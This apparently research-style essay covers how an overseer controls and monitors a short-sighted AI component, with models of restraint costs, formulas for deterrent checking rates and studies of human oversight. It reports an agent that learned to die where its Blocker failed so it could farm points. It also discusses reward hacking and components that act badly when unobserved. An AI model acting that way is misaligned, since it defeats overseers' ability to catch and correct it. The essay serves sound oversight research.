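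When a task has no fixed end, the algorithm may never settle on a policy. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, describe a task with two states. In the first, the agent receives a penalty of 2 for each step it stays, or a penalty of 6 for leaving to the second, where it receives no further penalties. They discount future penalties using an equal mixture of the discount factors 0.99 and 0.01, and let the agent choose its probability of leaving, with a small bonus for randomness. A related algorithm, policy iteration, ended up alternating between a policy that leaves with a probability of about 1% and one that leaves with a probability above 99.9%.

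Peysakhovich's algorithm also cycles on this task if γ1 = 0.01, γ2 = 0.99, ψ = 1 and the only actions are to stay or leave. After a round in which it chooses to leave, V1 and V2 are both −6. Leaving always scores −12, while staying scores about −10 in the next round, −11.9 in the second and −13.8 in the third. The algorithm therefore chooses to stay in the first two rounds and leave in the third, and it repeats this cycle forever.

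The cycle arises because the agent is better off waiting if it will leave soon anyway, but better off leaving now if it would otherwise stay for a long time. Leaving with a probability of about 48% at each step is an equilibrium, while always staying and always leaving are not. Peysakhovich's model allows only deterministic policies, so it excludes this equilibrium.

Other researchers have found that this difficulty is common over an infinite horizon. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, give a two-state example with a mixture of two exponential discount rates that has no deterministic equilibrium. They also prove that a randomized equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) shows that problems where the only decision is when to stop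 have a unique equilibrium if the horizon is finite but may have none if it is infinite. In another stopping problem, from *Conditional Optimal Stopping* (2019), equilibria exist only if the agent's rule can change with time.

Cao and Wang prove that their version of policy iteration converges quickly if discounting is strong enough, which requires even the larger, more patient discount factor to be small. This condition is harder to meet when the overseer is patient, which is when it is most useful. The condition is only sufficient, though, and their algorithm did converge in a six-state example with factors of 0.85 and 0.10.

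None of this affects the naive case, where the overseer solves an ordinary problem with a single discount factor.

### What an outside observer would infer

A system that acts on a compromise between two sets of rewards can mislead anyone who assumes it has only one set. Suppose ψ = 5 and the system takes A on the spot. The overseer would welcome a way to commit to B, but an observer who assumes a single exponential discounter will conclude that its discount factor is at most 1/3 and that it has no use for such a commitment. An observer who also saw the system commit to B a step ahead would notice that something was wrong, because a discount factor of at most 1/3 can't explain that choice.

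Peysakhovich tested this kind of mistake with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior. The observer assumes a rule linking rewards to choices and searches for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. In the usual rule, a single agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). A small β means the agent nearly always takes its best action.

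For the observed behavior, Peysakhovich generated 50 paths on the donut grid for each type of component, starting from any square without food and using β = 0.01. Peysakhovich then tried to recover the rewards using three models, one that assumed a single rational agent, one that assumed a naive component and one that assumed a sophisticated component. All three used the true discount factors, so incorrect discount factors could not cause errors. Peysakhovich averaged the results over 16 repetitions.

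| Model that the observer assumed | Naive component's behavior | Sophisticated component's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| One rational agent | Wrong: the agent likes donuts | Wrong: the agent likes donuts |
| Naive component | Correct: only the component likes donuts | Wrong |
| Sophisticated component | Correct order of preferences | Correct: only the component likes donuts |

The rational-agent model went wrong because the system eats the donut when it starts nearby. The model has a single reward function, so it can explain this only by giving the donut a positive reward. An assistant that relied on the model would offer the dieter a donut when the alternative was nothing, although the donut is worth −1 to the overseer. Peysakhovich argues that such interventions would do harm but did not simulate any. The argument assumes that the overseer's reward is the right measure of the person's welfare.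 For an AI system, we would need a separate reason to treat the overseer's goals as the ones that matter.

The successful results came under favorable conditions, since the observer knew the layout of the grid and both discount factors and had to infer only how much each of the two systems valued two items. Even so, methods that improved the fit by small steps gave very poor answers, and Peysakhovich had to use a slower global search. The naive model's errors also show that knowing there are two systems isn't enough if the observer is wrong about what the component expects.

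More data would not necessarily help. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent doesn't discount exponentially, even unlimited observations of its behavior generally leave too many possible reward functions for an observer to identify the right policy. Their theorems concern agents with one reward function, so they don't directly cover a component and overseer with different reward functions. But they are relevant to the running example, where the two share the same rewards and their compromise discounts by a mixture of exponentials. An observer may need evidence beyond such a system's behavior to identify the overseer's objective.

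## What does restraint cost, and how does the cost grow?

The examples so far have mostly used a linear control cost, in which the overseer incurs ψ for every unit of reward that the component gives up. Doubling the temptation doubles the cost, and earlier restraint doesn't affect it. Other cost rules lead to different conclusions about when an overseer should step in.

Even a linear cost can become large if the temptation persists. Suppose an option is worth S to a naive component and will still be available at the next step if the overseer refuses it now. Each refusal delays the component's expected reward by one step, which lowers its value from S to 0.2S when γ1 = 0.2. The overseer therefore incurs a cost of 0.8ψS at every step. Discounted at γ2 = 0.9, these costs add up to 8ψS, while a single refusal that removed the option for good would cost only ψS. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) point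 out that the same person might refuse a temptation once and for all but give in to one that keeps coming back.

### Paying for an option that nobody takes

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) starts from a person's preferences about menus and does not assume two selves. In the morning, someone prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but knows the hamburger will be tempting at noon. If she would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers, even though she would resist ordering one, having the hamburger on the menu must cost her something.

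They give the value of a menu M as

U(M) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any option on the menu. The function u measures how good an option is when there is nothing else to choose, and v measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. Her cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she chooses.

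In the running example, we can let u be the overseer's value and v be ψ times the component's value. With ψ = 2, A has u = 1 and v = 2, while B has u = 2.7 and v = 1.2. A menu with only B is worth 2.7. If A is also available, the system chooses B because u + v is 3.9 for B and 3 for A, but the menu is worth 3.9 − 2 = 1.9. Adding A therefore lowers the menu's value by 0.8, even though the system doesn't take it. With ψ = 5, the system takes A and the menu is worth 1, so removing A would raise the menu's value by 1.7.

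The formula follows from four axioms, three of which are close to the standard ones for choice under uncertainty. Under the fourth, set betweenness, if someone prefers one menu to another, the combined menu is no better than the first and no worse than the second. As a result, only the most tempting option affects the cost of restraint, so adding a second hamburger to the menu does not raise it.

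Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that longer menus might be more tempting or harder to process, and that people may not know in advance what will tempt them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that set betweenness is too restrictive. An overseer that had to reject tempting options one at a time would probably also violate it.

### When twice the temptation costs more than twice as much

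With a linear cost and ψ = 1, resisting two temptations of size 1 costs 2, whether they come together or separately. If the cost is instead the square of the reward the component gives up, resisting them costs 1² + 1² = 2 when they come separately and 2² = 4 together. A cost like this is convex, meaning each additional unit of restraint costs more than the last.

Fudenberg and Levine (2011) argue for convexity in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, partly from experiments in which people who had to remember other things were more likely to eat dessert. A convex cost explains this if remembering and resisting use the same mental resources. Under the squared rule, resisting a temptation of size 1 normally costs 1, but if memory already uses 1 unit, resisting it costs 2² − 1² = 3. Under a linear rule, the memory task would not change the cost of resisting.

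A convex cost also predicts that people act more patiently when a choice is less likely to take effect. Suppose the component gives no weight to the future, so it loses 1 if B is chosen over A, while the overseer gains 1.7. Restraint costs 2 under both a linear rule with ψ = 2 and a rule that doubles the square of the component's loss, so the overseer allows A in both cases. If the choice has only a 50% chance of taking effect, the component's expected loss falls to 0.5 and the overseer's expected gain falls to 0.85. The linear cost falls to 1, so the overseer still allows A, but the squared cost falls to 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, so the overseer enforces B.

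Fudenberg and Levine found this pattern in hypothetical choices that Keren and Roelofsma collected in 1995:

| Choice | Share choosing the earlier payment if it is certain | Share choosing it if each payment has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $175 now or $192 in 4 weeks | 82% | 39% |
| $175 in 26 weeks or $192 in 30 weeks | 37% | 33% |

A linear cost can explain why delaying both payments made people more patient, but not why uncertainty did. A later study failed to find the effect of uncertainty, though its sample was very small. Fudenberg and Levine fit most of the experiments they examined with one set of parameters, in which the short-run self looks ahead about a day. But their fit to an experiment on mental load and risk was very sensitive to the parameter values. The evidence therefore supports a rising cost more strongly than any particular curve.

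### A resource that runs down

A convex cost also creates a problem of timing. Suppose an overseer with the squared cost gains 1.7 from resisting each of two temptations of size 1. If they come one step apart, each costs 1 to resist, so the overseer resists both. If they come together, resisting the second adds 3 to the cost, so the overseer resists only one. In the 2011 model, a step of any length separates the two decisions completely, so a delay of a microsecond would halve the cost of resisting both.

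To remove this implausible jump, Fudenberg and Levine assumed in their 2012 paper that restraint uses up a stock of mental resources:

1. When the short-run self gives up some reward, the stock falls.
2. The stock recovers gradually, up to a maximum.
3. The stock has other uses, and each further unit lost does more harm to them than the last.

The cost of restraint is the value of those other uses, which the person loses until the stock recovers. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the shortfall, and a share k of the first shortfall remains when the second temptation arrives. Resisting the first temptation creates a shortfall of 1 and costs 1. Resisting the second increases the shortfall from k to 1 + k, which adds (1 + k)² − k² = 1 + 2k. If we ignore discounting between the two decisions, the total is 2 + 2k. This is 4 if the stock has no time to recover, 3 if it is halfway back, and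 2 if it has fully recovered. Under these assumptions, a microsecond's delay between the temptations barely changes the total.

The stock also explains why someone might resist for a while and then give in. If the cost is the same every time and the temptation doesn't change, the best plan is to give in either immediately or never. But if the stock doesn't recover, successive refusals of size 1 cost 1, 3, 5 and so on, so an overseer that gains 4 from each refusal should refuse twice and then give in. The overseer could have planned this from the beginning, though it might look like a failure to someone who watched only the third choice.

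For similar reasons, it can be best to resist a temptation for a while and then pay to remove it. Fudenberg and Levine cite an experiment by Houser and colleagues (2010) in which people working on paid tasks could pay to lose access to a web browser, and some waited before paying. Fudenberg and Levine do not treat this as confirmation, because the instructions didn't tell participants whether they would have another chance to pay later.

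The resource is often impossible to detect from choices. Fudenberg and Levine prove that it makes no difference when there is only one decision and the stock starts full. It also makes no difference when depletion, recovery and the value of the stock are all linear. In that case, a resource that recovers quickly and matters a lot leads to the same choices as one that recovers slowly and matters little. Detecting it would require several decisions close together, with the cost of restraint rising as the stock falls.

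### Evidence from human effort

Fudenberg and Levine took the idea of a limited stock from the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues, who in 1998 used the term ego depletion for a temporary loss of self-control after exerting it. In the usual experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control, another does an easier version, and then both do a second task that requires self-control. In *Temptation at Work* (2013), Bucciol, Houser and Piovesan used a more natural temptation. They asked some participants not to join others in watching a funny video for ten minutes, and found that these participants were less productive on a later task than people who had nothing to resist.

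Larger studies have mostly found little or no effect. *A Multi-Site Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Vohs et al., 2021) reports results from 3,531 people tested in 36 laboratories. The groups differed by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was 0.30, roughly the size the researchers had expected. An exploratory analysis that included all participants gave 0.08, with a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset* cites two other multi-laboratory studies with estimates of 0.04 and 0.10.

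Supporters of the theory reply that the experiments were too weak. According to *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay defending the theory, an earlier replication mostly failed to deplete its participants, so it hardly tested the theory. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the 36-laboratory study doesn't settle the question.

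*Revisiting Ego Depletion* therefore used a demanding task that lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and found effects of 0.31 to 0.35 across 14 samples with 2,078 people in total. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts that this evidence is compelling but thinks it shows mental exhaustion rather than the quickly depleted resource that the theory originally proposed. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* reports an online experiment in which depletion did not increase the longer people worked.

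Long, hard mental work therefore probably makes later self-control somewhat worse, but there is much less reason to believe that a few minutes of restraint does. We can't tell from either result whether the cost is convex, because comparing one tired group with one rested group can't reveal the shape of a curve. In *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013) combined brain-imaging studies and found that self-control and the registration of mental effort are anatomically linked. This suggests that self-control has a cost, but it doesn't show how quickly the cost grows.

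### Measuring distance from the default

Information theory offers a cost that depends on how far the overseer moves the system's behavior from the component's default, whether or not the component loses any reward. Suppose the component chooses each action a with probability π1(a), and the overseer changes this probability to π(a). The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) between the two policies is

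D = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π1(a)]

The sum is over all actions, and D is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. D is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the overseer makes rare actions common.

If the control cost is λD, the overseer maximizes

Σ π(a)Q2(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π1(a)]

where Q2(a) is the overseer's value for action a. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(a),

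Q2(a) − λ log[π(a)/π1(a)] − λ

must therefore be the same for every action. It follows that log[π(a)/π1(a)] equals Q2(a)/λ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

π(a) ∝ π1(a) exp(Q2(a)/λ)

and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add to 1.

Suppose the component chooses B 10% of the time and A otherwise, so the odds of B are 1 to 9. Suppose also that the overseer values B 1.7 more than A. With λ = 1, the overseer multiplies the odds by exp(1.7), or about 5.5, so the system chooses B about 38% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the factor is exp(3.4), or about 30, and the system chooses B about 77% of the time.

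The divergence rises faster as B becomes more likely. Raising the probability of B from 10% to 38% adds 0.27 nats, raising it from 38% to 77% adds another 0.98, and raising it from 77% to certainty adds another 1.05. If the component never took B by default, making the system take it would require an infinite divergence.

This cost is still additive across independent decisions. Making B certain in two such choices takes 2 × 2.3 = 4.6 nats, whether the choices come together or separately, so this cost avoids the squared rule's timing problem.

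There is also a direct connection to the weighted sum Q2 + ψQ1 from Peysakhovich's model. Suppose the component's default probabilities are proportional to exp(Q1(a)/β), where a small β means that it nearly always takes its favorite action. The overseer's best policy is then proportional to

exp[(Q2(a) + (λ/β)Q1(a))/λ]

This is a randomized version of the earlier compromise, with ψ = λ/β. In the running example, the component values A 0.4 more than B, so a 10% default chance of B implies that β is about 0.18. With λ = 1, ψ is about 5.5, above the threshold of 4.25 at which A becomes the better choice, so the system usually takes A. With λ = 0.5, ψ is about 2.7, which is below the threshold, so the system usually takes B.

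Developers often use the same penalty when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. The model's reward for each response is a score, usually from a second model that predicts human ratings, minus λ times the model's divergence from the starting model. Developers include the penalty because the scores are less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of text, where the model might earn high scores through reward hacking. The default here is the starting model, and it acts as a safeguard, whereas in the running example the default is what the overseer wants to change. A large λ will also help preserve any short-sighted habits the starting model has.

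The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, so small changes add up. An average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens. However, the penalty applies only during training, so the trained model doesn't have to overcome the old default each time someone uses it.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

Designers may find it easier to decide how much of something they will accept than to choose λ. In constrained reinforcement learning, they set that amount as a limit, and training looks for the highest-reward policy that stays within it. For example, a warehouse robot might have to make as many deliveries as possible while averaging at most two collisions per 1,000 trips.

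A common method gives each collision a penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it during training. The algorithm raises the penalty if the robot collides too often and lowers it, though never below zero, if the robot is well within the limit. When training settles on the best policy, the multiplier equals the rate at which the robot loses reward as the limit tightens. If it is 30 deliveries per collision, reducing the limit from 2 collisions to 1.9 results in about 3 fewer deliveries.

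The λ in the divergence cost is also a multiplier. If the designer limits the divergence to 0.27 nats, the best policy takes B 38% of the time, and the multiplier is 1. Tightening the limit by 0.01 nats would therefore reduce the overseer's reward by about 0.01 units. At a limit of 1.25 nats, the multiplier is 0.5. Above 2.3 nats, it is zero, because the overseer can already make B certain and a looser limit would not increase its reward.

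The multiplier measures the cost of a small change in the limit, so it doesn't give the limit's total cost. It may also change quickly as the limit tightens. If the robot can avoid most collisions by slowing down at corners but can avoid the last few only by stopping completely, the multiplier will rise sharply as the limit nears zero collisions. The limit usually applies to an average, so a robot that meets it can still exceed it on some days.

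### Which costs can a designer measure?

| Cost rule | Cost of resisting two equal temptations | What the designer has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same together or apart | How much reward the component gives up |
| Convex | Higher together | The cost of restraint for temptations of several sizes |
| Limited resource | Higher when they are close in time | How restraint affects later work, and how soon the effect fades |
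| KL divergence | The same together or apart, if the choices are independent | The probability of each action with and without the overseer |
| Lagrange multiplier | Depends on the limit | How much reward the system loses when the limit tightens |

KL divergence is the easiest to measure if the designer has access to both policies, because it requires only their probabilities. But its size may have little to do with how much the change in behavior matters. Suppose a model says yes half the time when asked whether to delete a user's files. Making it always say no produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats, while rewording a long answer might produce 10 nats and change nothing important.

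The linear and convex rules require the component's estimate of the reward it gives up. Designers can read this estimate directly if they trained the component to produce value estimates. Otherwise they have to infer it from the component's behavior, which may not contain enough information.

Gul and Pesendorfer's menus suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the component's values. The designer could give a system the same task with and without a tempting shortcut, leave out the runs where it takes the shortcut, and compare its performance in the rest. If the work is slower or worse when the shortcut is available, refusing it has a cost. Offering two shortcuts together, then separating them by different intervals, would show whether the cost is convex and whether it carries over to later decisions.

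The human evidence gives us little reason to expect a particular result in a language model. Even if people run short of willpower, a model with fixed parameters doesn't carry fatigue from one conversation to the next. But the reasoning behind Fudenberg and Levine's stock of willpower doesn't depend on biology. Suppose a model has 1,000 tokens for reasoning and has to use some of them to check its impulses. It can give up the least useful tokens first, but each further check takes tokens that matter more to the task, so the cost of restraint is convex. If the designer can easily provide more tokens, the cost will be closer to linear.

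## What does watching cost, and how often should the overseer look?

An overseer incurs a control cost only when it makes the component act against its own preference. But watching the component takes labor, computing or time even if the overseer changes nothing. For example, an hour's driving lesson takes an hour of the instructor's time even if the instructor never touches the controls.

An overseer can reduce this monitoring cost by looking less often, but how much less depends on why it looks. To deter the component from doing something, it has to keep checking for as long as the component has an incentive to do it. If it is only learning which actions are good, it can stop once it has learned them.

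### Checking as a deterrent

Suppose a forbidden action gives the component an immediate gain of g. The overseer checks a random share p of all actions, and if it catches a forbidden one, the component loses L after d steps. The component gives a loss d steps away a weight of γ1ᵈ, so it expects to lose pγ1ᵈL. The overseer deters it if this is at least g, which requires

p ≥ g / (γ1ᵈL)

With g = 1 and L = 8, the overseer has to check the following share of actions:

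| Steps until the penalty | γ1 = 0.2 | γ1 = 0.5 | γ1 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | Impossible | 50% | 15% |
| 3 | Impossible | 100% | 17% |
| 4 | Impossible | Impossible | 19% |

An immediate penalty works equally well on all three components. For the component with γ1 = 0.5, each step of delay doubles the required checking rate. At three steps, the overseer has to check everything. At four, the discounted penalty is only 0.5, which is less than the gain, so even certain detection would not deter the component.

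A larger penalty helps, but the penalty needed becomes absurdly large when the component is very short-sighted. With γ1 = 0.2 and a penalty ten steps away, L would have to be nearly 10 million even if the overseer checked every action. With γ1 = 0, no delayed penalty works, so the overseer has to block the component or penalize it immediately.

Blocking also makes late penalties more useful. If a check stops the action before the component gains anything, the component gets g only when the overseer isn't looking, and the required checking rate falls to g / (g + γ1ᵈL). For the component with γ1 = 0.5 and a penalty three steps away, the rate falls from 100% to 50%, but with γ1 = 0 it stays at 100%.

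The formula assumes that the component knows p and L and can't predict the checks. If the component can tell when the overseer is looking, it can take the forbidden action at other times. The formula also assumes that a check always reveals a forbidden action. If a check reveals it only half the time, the overseer has to check twice as often.

When deterrence works, checks stop finding anything, which weakens the overseer's reason to keep checking. Suppose each check costs c, and catching a forbidden action saves the overseer H. An overseer that decides afresh each time will check only if the chance of a forbidden action is at least c/H. In equilibrium, the component takes the forbidden action exactly that often. With c = 0.1 and H = 2, that is 5% of the time. An overseer that commits in advance to checking slightly more often than deterrence requires can reduce forbidden actions to zero.

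Economists study broader versions of this situation as principal-agent problems, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent with different aims and can't fully observe what the agent does. A principal can't deter an agent that has nothing to lose, so it may have to give the agent something worth keeping, such as a well-paid job. If the principal checks a quarter of the agent's actions and can dismiss it at once, the job must be worth at least 4 more than the agent's alternatives to deter misconduct that would gain the agent 1. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. Rents tend to be higher when tasks are complex and opaque, and lower when several agents compete for the work.

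These models usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, and they rarely consider an agent more capable than its principal. Neither simplification is safe for the overseer of an advanced AI system, because the overseer can't check for a forbidden action it hasn't thought of.

A penalty applied during training changes the policy, so the component doesn't have to foresee it. The weight of a late penalty then depends on the discount factor used in training, not on γ1. If that factor is 0.99 and the penalty comes three steps after the action, checking about 13% of actions is enough to make the forbidden action unprofitable in training. But if the penalty comes after the optimization horizon has ended, it doesn't count against the action in training.

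### The price of a human watcher

Deterring most mistakes isn't enough when a single one would be a catastrophe. In an early experiment from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame while a reinforcement learning agent learned an Atari game. If the agent was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours, a network trained on the person's decisions, called the Blocker, took over.

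They calculated the time the person has to spend as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In the game Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This comes to about 4.4 hours.

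The figure was low because the agent made mistakes often. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had behaved that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. An overseer therefore has to watch a better-behaved component for longer to find each mistake.

These 2017 measurements come from simple games, but we can put other numbers into the formula. Suppose a reviewer needs a minute to judge each action of a software agent, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an automated monitor needs 120 examples of dangerous actions. The reviewer would need 2,000 hours to find them, or about a year of full-time work.

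The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier Road Runner Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to die in a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Dying there let the agent repeat the first level and earn more points. By then the person had long stopped watching. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

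They also tested a penalty without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so by the deterrence formula the agent should have stopped causing catastrophes, but it never did. In Pong, as the agent trained further and stopped trying the forbidden action, it seemed to forget what it had learned about it. The probability of trying the action again varied between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always take its highest-ranked action, the attempts stopped. A penalty may therefore have to continue for as long as training does. Blocking has the advantage of working even when the agent has forgotten what it learned.

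In most systems where people guide a robot's learning, the operator still has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to an intervention agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, with human takeover as a backup. This replaces some of the operator's labor with computing, but the operator still has to be available.

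### Paying to see the reward

People also have to judge outcomes during training, and their labor is a large part of the cost of building a reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) points out that standard reinforcement learning leaves out this cost. In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees the reward for an action only if it pays a fee, so it must decide when seeing the reward is worth the fee.

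Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons at each step. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. The agent can press the second button once and pay c to see the result. This first press has the same expected reward as the safe button. Afterwards, there is a 50% chance that the agent can earn an extra 0.5 at every step, so the information is worth 0.25 per step from the next step on. The total value is

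0.25γ / (1 − γ)

The agent should give up as much as 2.25 units of reward to see the button's reward when γ = 0.9, but no more than about 0.06 when γ = 0.2. A short-sighted component that controls its own supervision will therefore request too little of it by the overseer's standards, even if it has no incentive to hide anything. In this example one look is enough, because the button's reward never changes.

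Real problems are harder because each look affects what the agent will want to find out later. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the exact calculation as intractable even for a row of buttons, and proposes approximate rules. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to observing the state of the environment. Its agent maximizes discounted rewards minus the cost of its observations. The agent learned about as fast as standard methods that observe everything, and did better when observation costs were included.

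In a monitored Markov decision process, which *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes, a monitor determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor has its own state, and at each step it shows the agent either a number or nothing. The agent may have to walk across a room and press a button before it can see any of the hidden rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contrasts this with active reinforcement learning, where accepting a penalty always reveals the reward. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the reward is always visible and monitoring carries no penalty, as *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes.

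Walking to the button brings no immediate reward, so a short-sighted agent may never do it. Other visible rewards don't solve the problem, because the agent can keep collecting them without learning anything about the hidden ones. A designer who wants a short-sighted component to learn from supervision should therefore make the feedback immediate and easy to get, or let the overseer decide when to provide it.

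### How rarely can an agent ask for help?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, at each step, either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of success is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

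The agent can learn from the mentor's advice because the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. But Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, if the share of steps on which the agent asks for advice falls to zero as the task gets longer, its chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even with a perfectly safe mentor.

Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where advice about one section tells the agent nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, two possible actions and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It can have advice about at most 10% of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. In their construction, a wrong choice can carry an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, because safety can't change much between similar situations. But after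 450,000 such choices, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

The result is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes. The agent then does the following at each step:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor at random and gives less weight to the candidate policies that would have acted differently.
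2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has already recommended that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. If not, it asks.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity test limits the danger of each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the task gets longer, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls toward zero.

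That share may fall very slowly. Their upper bound on it shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. To halve the bound, the task has to be 64 times as long with one feature and more than 4 trillion times as long with ten. An agent may need far fewer questions in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

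Avoiding catastrophe is also easier than doing a job well, since an agent might manage it by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward in tasks where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Under similar assumptions, the average gap in reward and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero.

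Both results depend on a mentor who is always available and an agent that follows the rule for when to ask. A short-sighted component might not follow that rule if the drawbacks of asking are immediate and the benefits come later.

### When both sides pay for oversight

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study the incentives of an agent that decides for itself whether to ask a human for oversight. A fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action at each step. The agent chooses to carry it out ("play") or defer ("ask"), and at the same time a human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead. The human can't overrule an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati left out that power to isolate the agent's reasons for deferring.

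In their main version, both players receive the same reward. It includes a large penalty for every unsafe action that goes ahead, and small penalties each time the agent asks and each time the human oversees. The human can therefore waste effort by overseeing when the agent hasn't asked.

Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to acting in one state. If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. The theorem has two assumptions:

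- The game has a potential, a single function Φ of both players' policies. When one player changes policy and the other doesn't, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ.
- The rest of the human's value, which depends only on the agent's policy, doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to acting. This rules out a human who benefits from questions for their own sake.

The proof is short. If the agent gains from the switch, Φ rises by the same amount. The human's value changes by that rise plus the change in the rest of the human's value. Neither is negative, so the human's value can't fall. When both players have the same reward, both assumptions hold automatically, but the conclusion is already obvious because whatever is good for one is good for the other. The theorem is more informative when the rewards differ, but a designer then has to show that the game still has a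 potential.

The players also share a discount factor, which makes the theorem hard to apply to a short-sighted component. Suppose the component and the overseer agree about every reward, asking reduces the reward by 0.1, and acting without asking leads to a penalty of 50 five steps later. With γ1 = 0.2, the component discounts the penalty to 0.016, so it gains 0.084 by not asking. With γ2 = 0.9, the overseer discounts the same penalty to 29.5, so it loses about 29.4 when the component doesn't ask.

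Overman and Bayati also prove that, with shared rewards, the safe arrangement with the lowest cost of oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can lower that cost by changing policy alone without making the system unsafe. They give a penalty size that should lead the players to prefer safe policies, but in their proof, a violation has full weight whenever it happens. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps away has only 37% of that weight, so the penalty may have to be larger.

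They first tested the game on a small grid. The fixed policy had learned an efficient route to a goal before the researchers put lava across it in three places. The simulated human could recognize lava but didn't know the best way around it, so it corrected the agent with a random safe move. As the two players learned, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps on which they asked or oversaw fell from about 50% to 28%.

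In a second version, the agent incurred a penalty of 0.05 for asking and the human a penalty of 0.5 for overseeing, and neither shared the other's penalty. The agent came to ask on about 40% of steps and the human to oversee on about 32%, again with no violations. A weaker form of the theorem covers this case, but it only limits the human's possible loss to about 200, four times the penalty for stepping into lava, so the guarantee explains little of the good result.

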